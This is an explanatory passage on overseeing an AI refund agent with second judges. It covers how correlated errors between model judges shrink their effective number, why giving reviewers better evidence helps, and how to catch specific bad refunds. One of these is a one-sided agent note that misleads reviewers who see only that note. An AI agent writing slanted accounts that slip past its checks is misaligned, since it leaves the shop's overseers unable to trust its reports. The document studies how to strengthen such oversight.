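The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges.

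If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98.2% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, about 1.3 percentage points better than a single judge. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the vote was slightly less accurate than the average judge.

The same calculation works for a shop that pays a refund only when the agent and a second model agree, and sends disagreements to a person. Suppose each model misjudges a fraction e of claims. The chance that both are wrong on the same claim is:

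e² + ρe(1 − e)

If e is 8% and errors are independent, the two models would agree on a wrong decision in about six of every 1,000 claims. With a correlation of 0.56, they would do so in about 48. The second model would send only about 65 claims to a person, and that number is low mostly because the two models often make the same mistake.

A less accurate judge can be more useful if its errors differ from the agent's. Suppose the second judge is a person who misjudges 15% of claims but whose errors correlate with the agent's at only 0.1. About 22 shared errors would remain, and someone would have to settle the roughly 187 claims on which the two disagreed. These correlations are assumptions, and the shop would need labelled claims to measure its own. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted sample to find judges' shared mistakes before choosing how to combine their votes.

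### Giving the second judge better evidence

Giving a reviewer access to the source can matter more than adding another judge. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. It could look up one line at a time, and its detection rate depended heavily on how many lines it could check.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
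|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Gurram's and Ray's results also suggest that new evidence helps more than additional judges with the same information. A second photo may therefore help the shop more than a second model.

People also need to use the evidence well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some programmers who missed silent defects had run only generic checks, while others had seen evidence of a defect and misread it. The approver at the refund desk should therefore have a specific task, such as checking for a fresh crack or for scuffs on every corner. Having the approver decide before opening the agent's note would also prevent the problem with the delivery company's labels.

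### Catching the three bad refunds

For **the worn suitcase**, the shop needs better evidence, because a second model looking at the same photo may well repeat the mistake. The shop should ask for another photo or have a person inspect the suitcase when the claim is worth the expense. For cheaper claims, it can inspect a random sample to measure how often the agent mistakes wear for damage. Sampling won't stop most mistaken refunds, but the shop can use the results to decide whether to keep using the agent for this decision.

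Compiled code can prevent most refunds for the wrong order by copying the order number from the item the customer selected. When a customer describes the damage only in a message, a second judge can compare the message with the order and, if the message is ambiguous, ask the customer to clarify.

A simple rule can help with **the one-sided note** by sending any refund request from a customer with three earlier damage claims to an approver who sees the original records. A second judge who reads only the agent's note will probably approve the refund too. The person who labels the sample would also record the bad refund as correct if the note were the only evidence.
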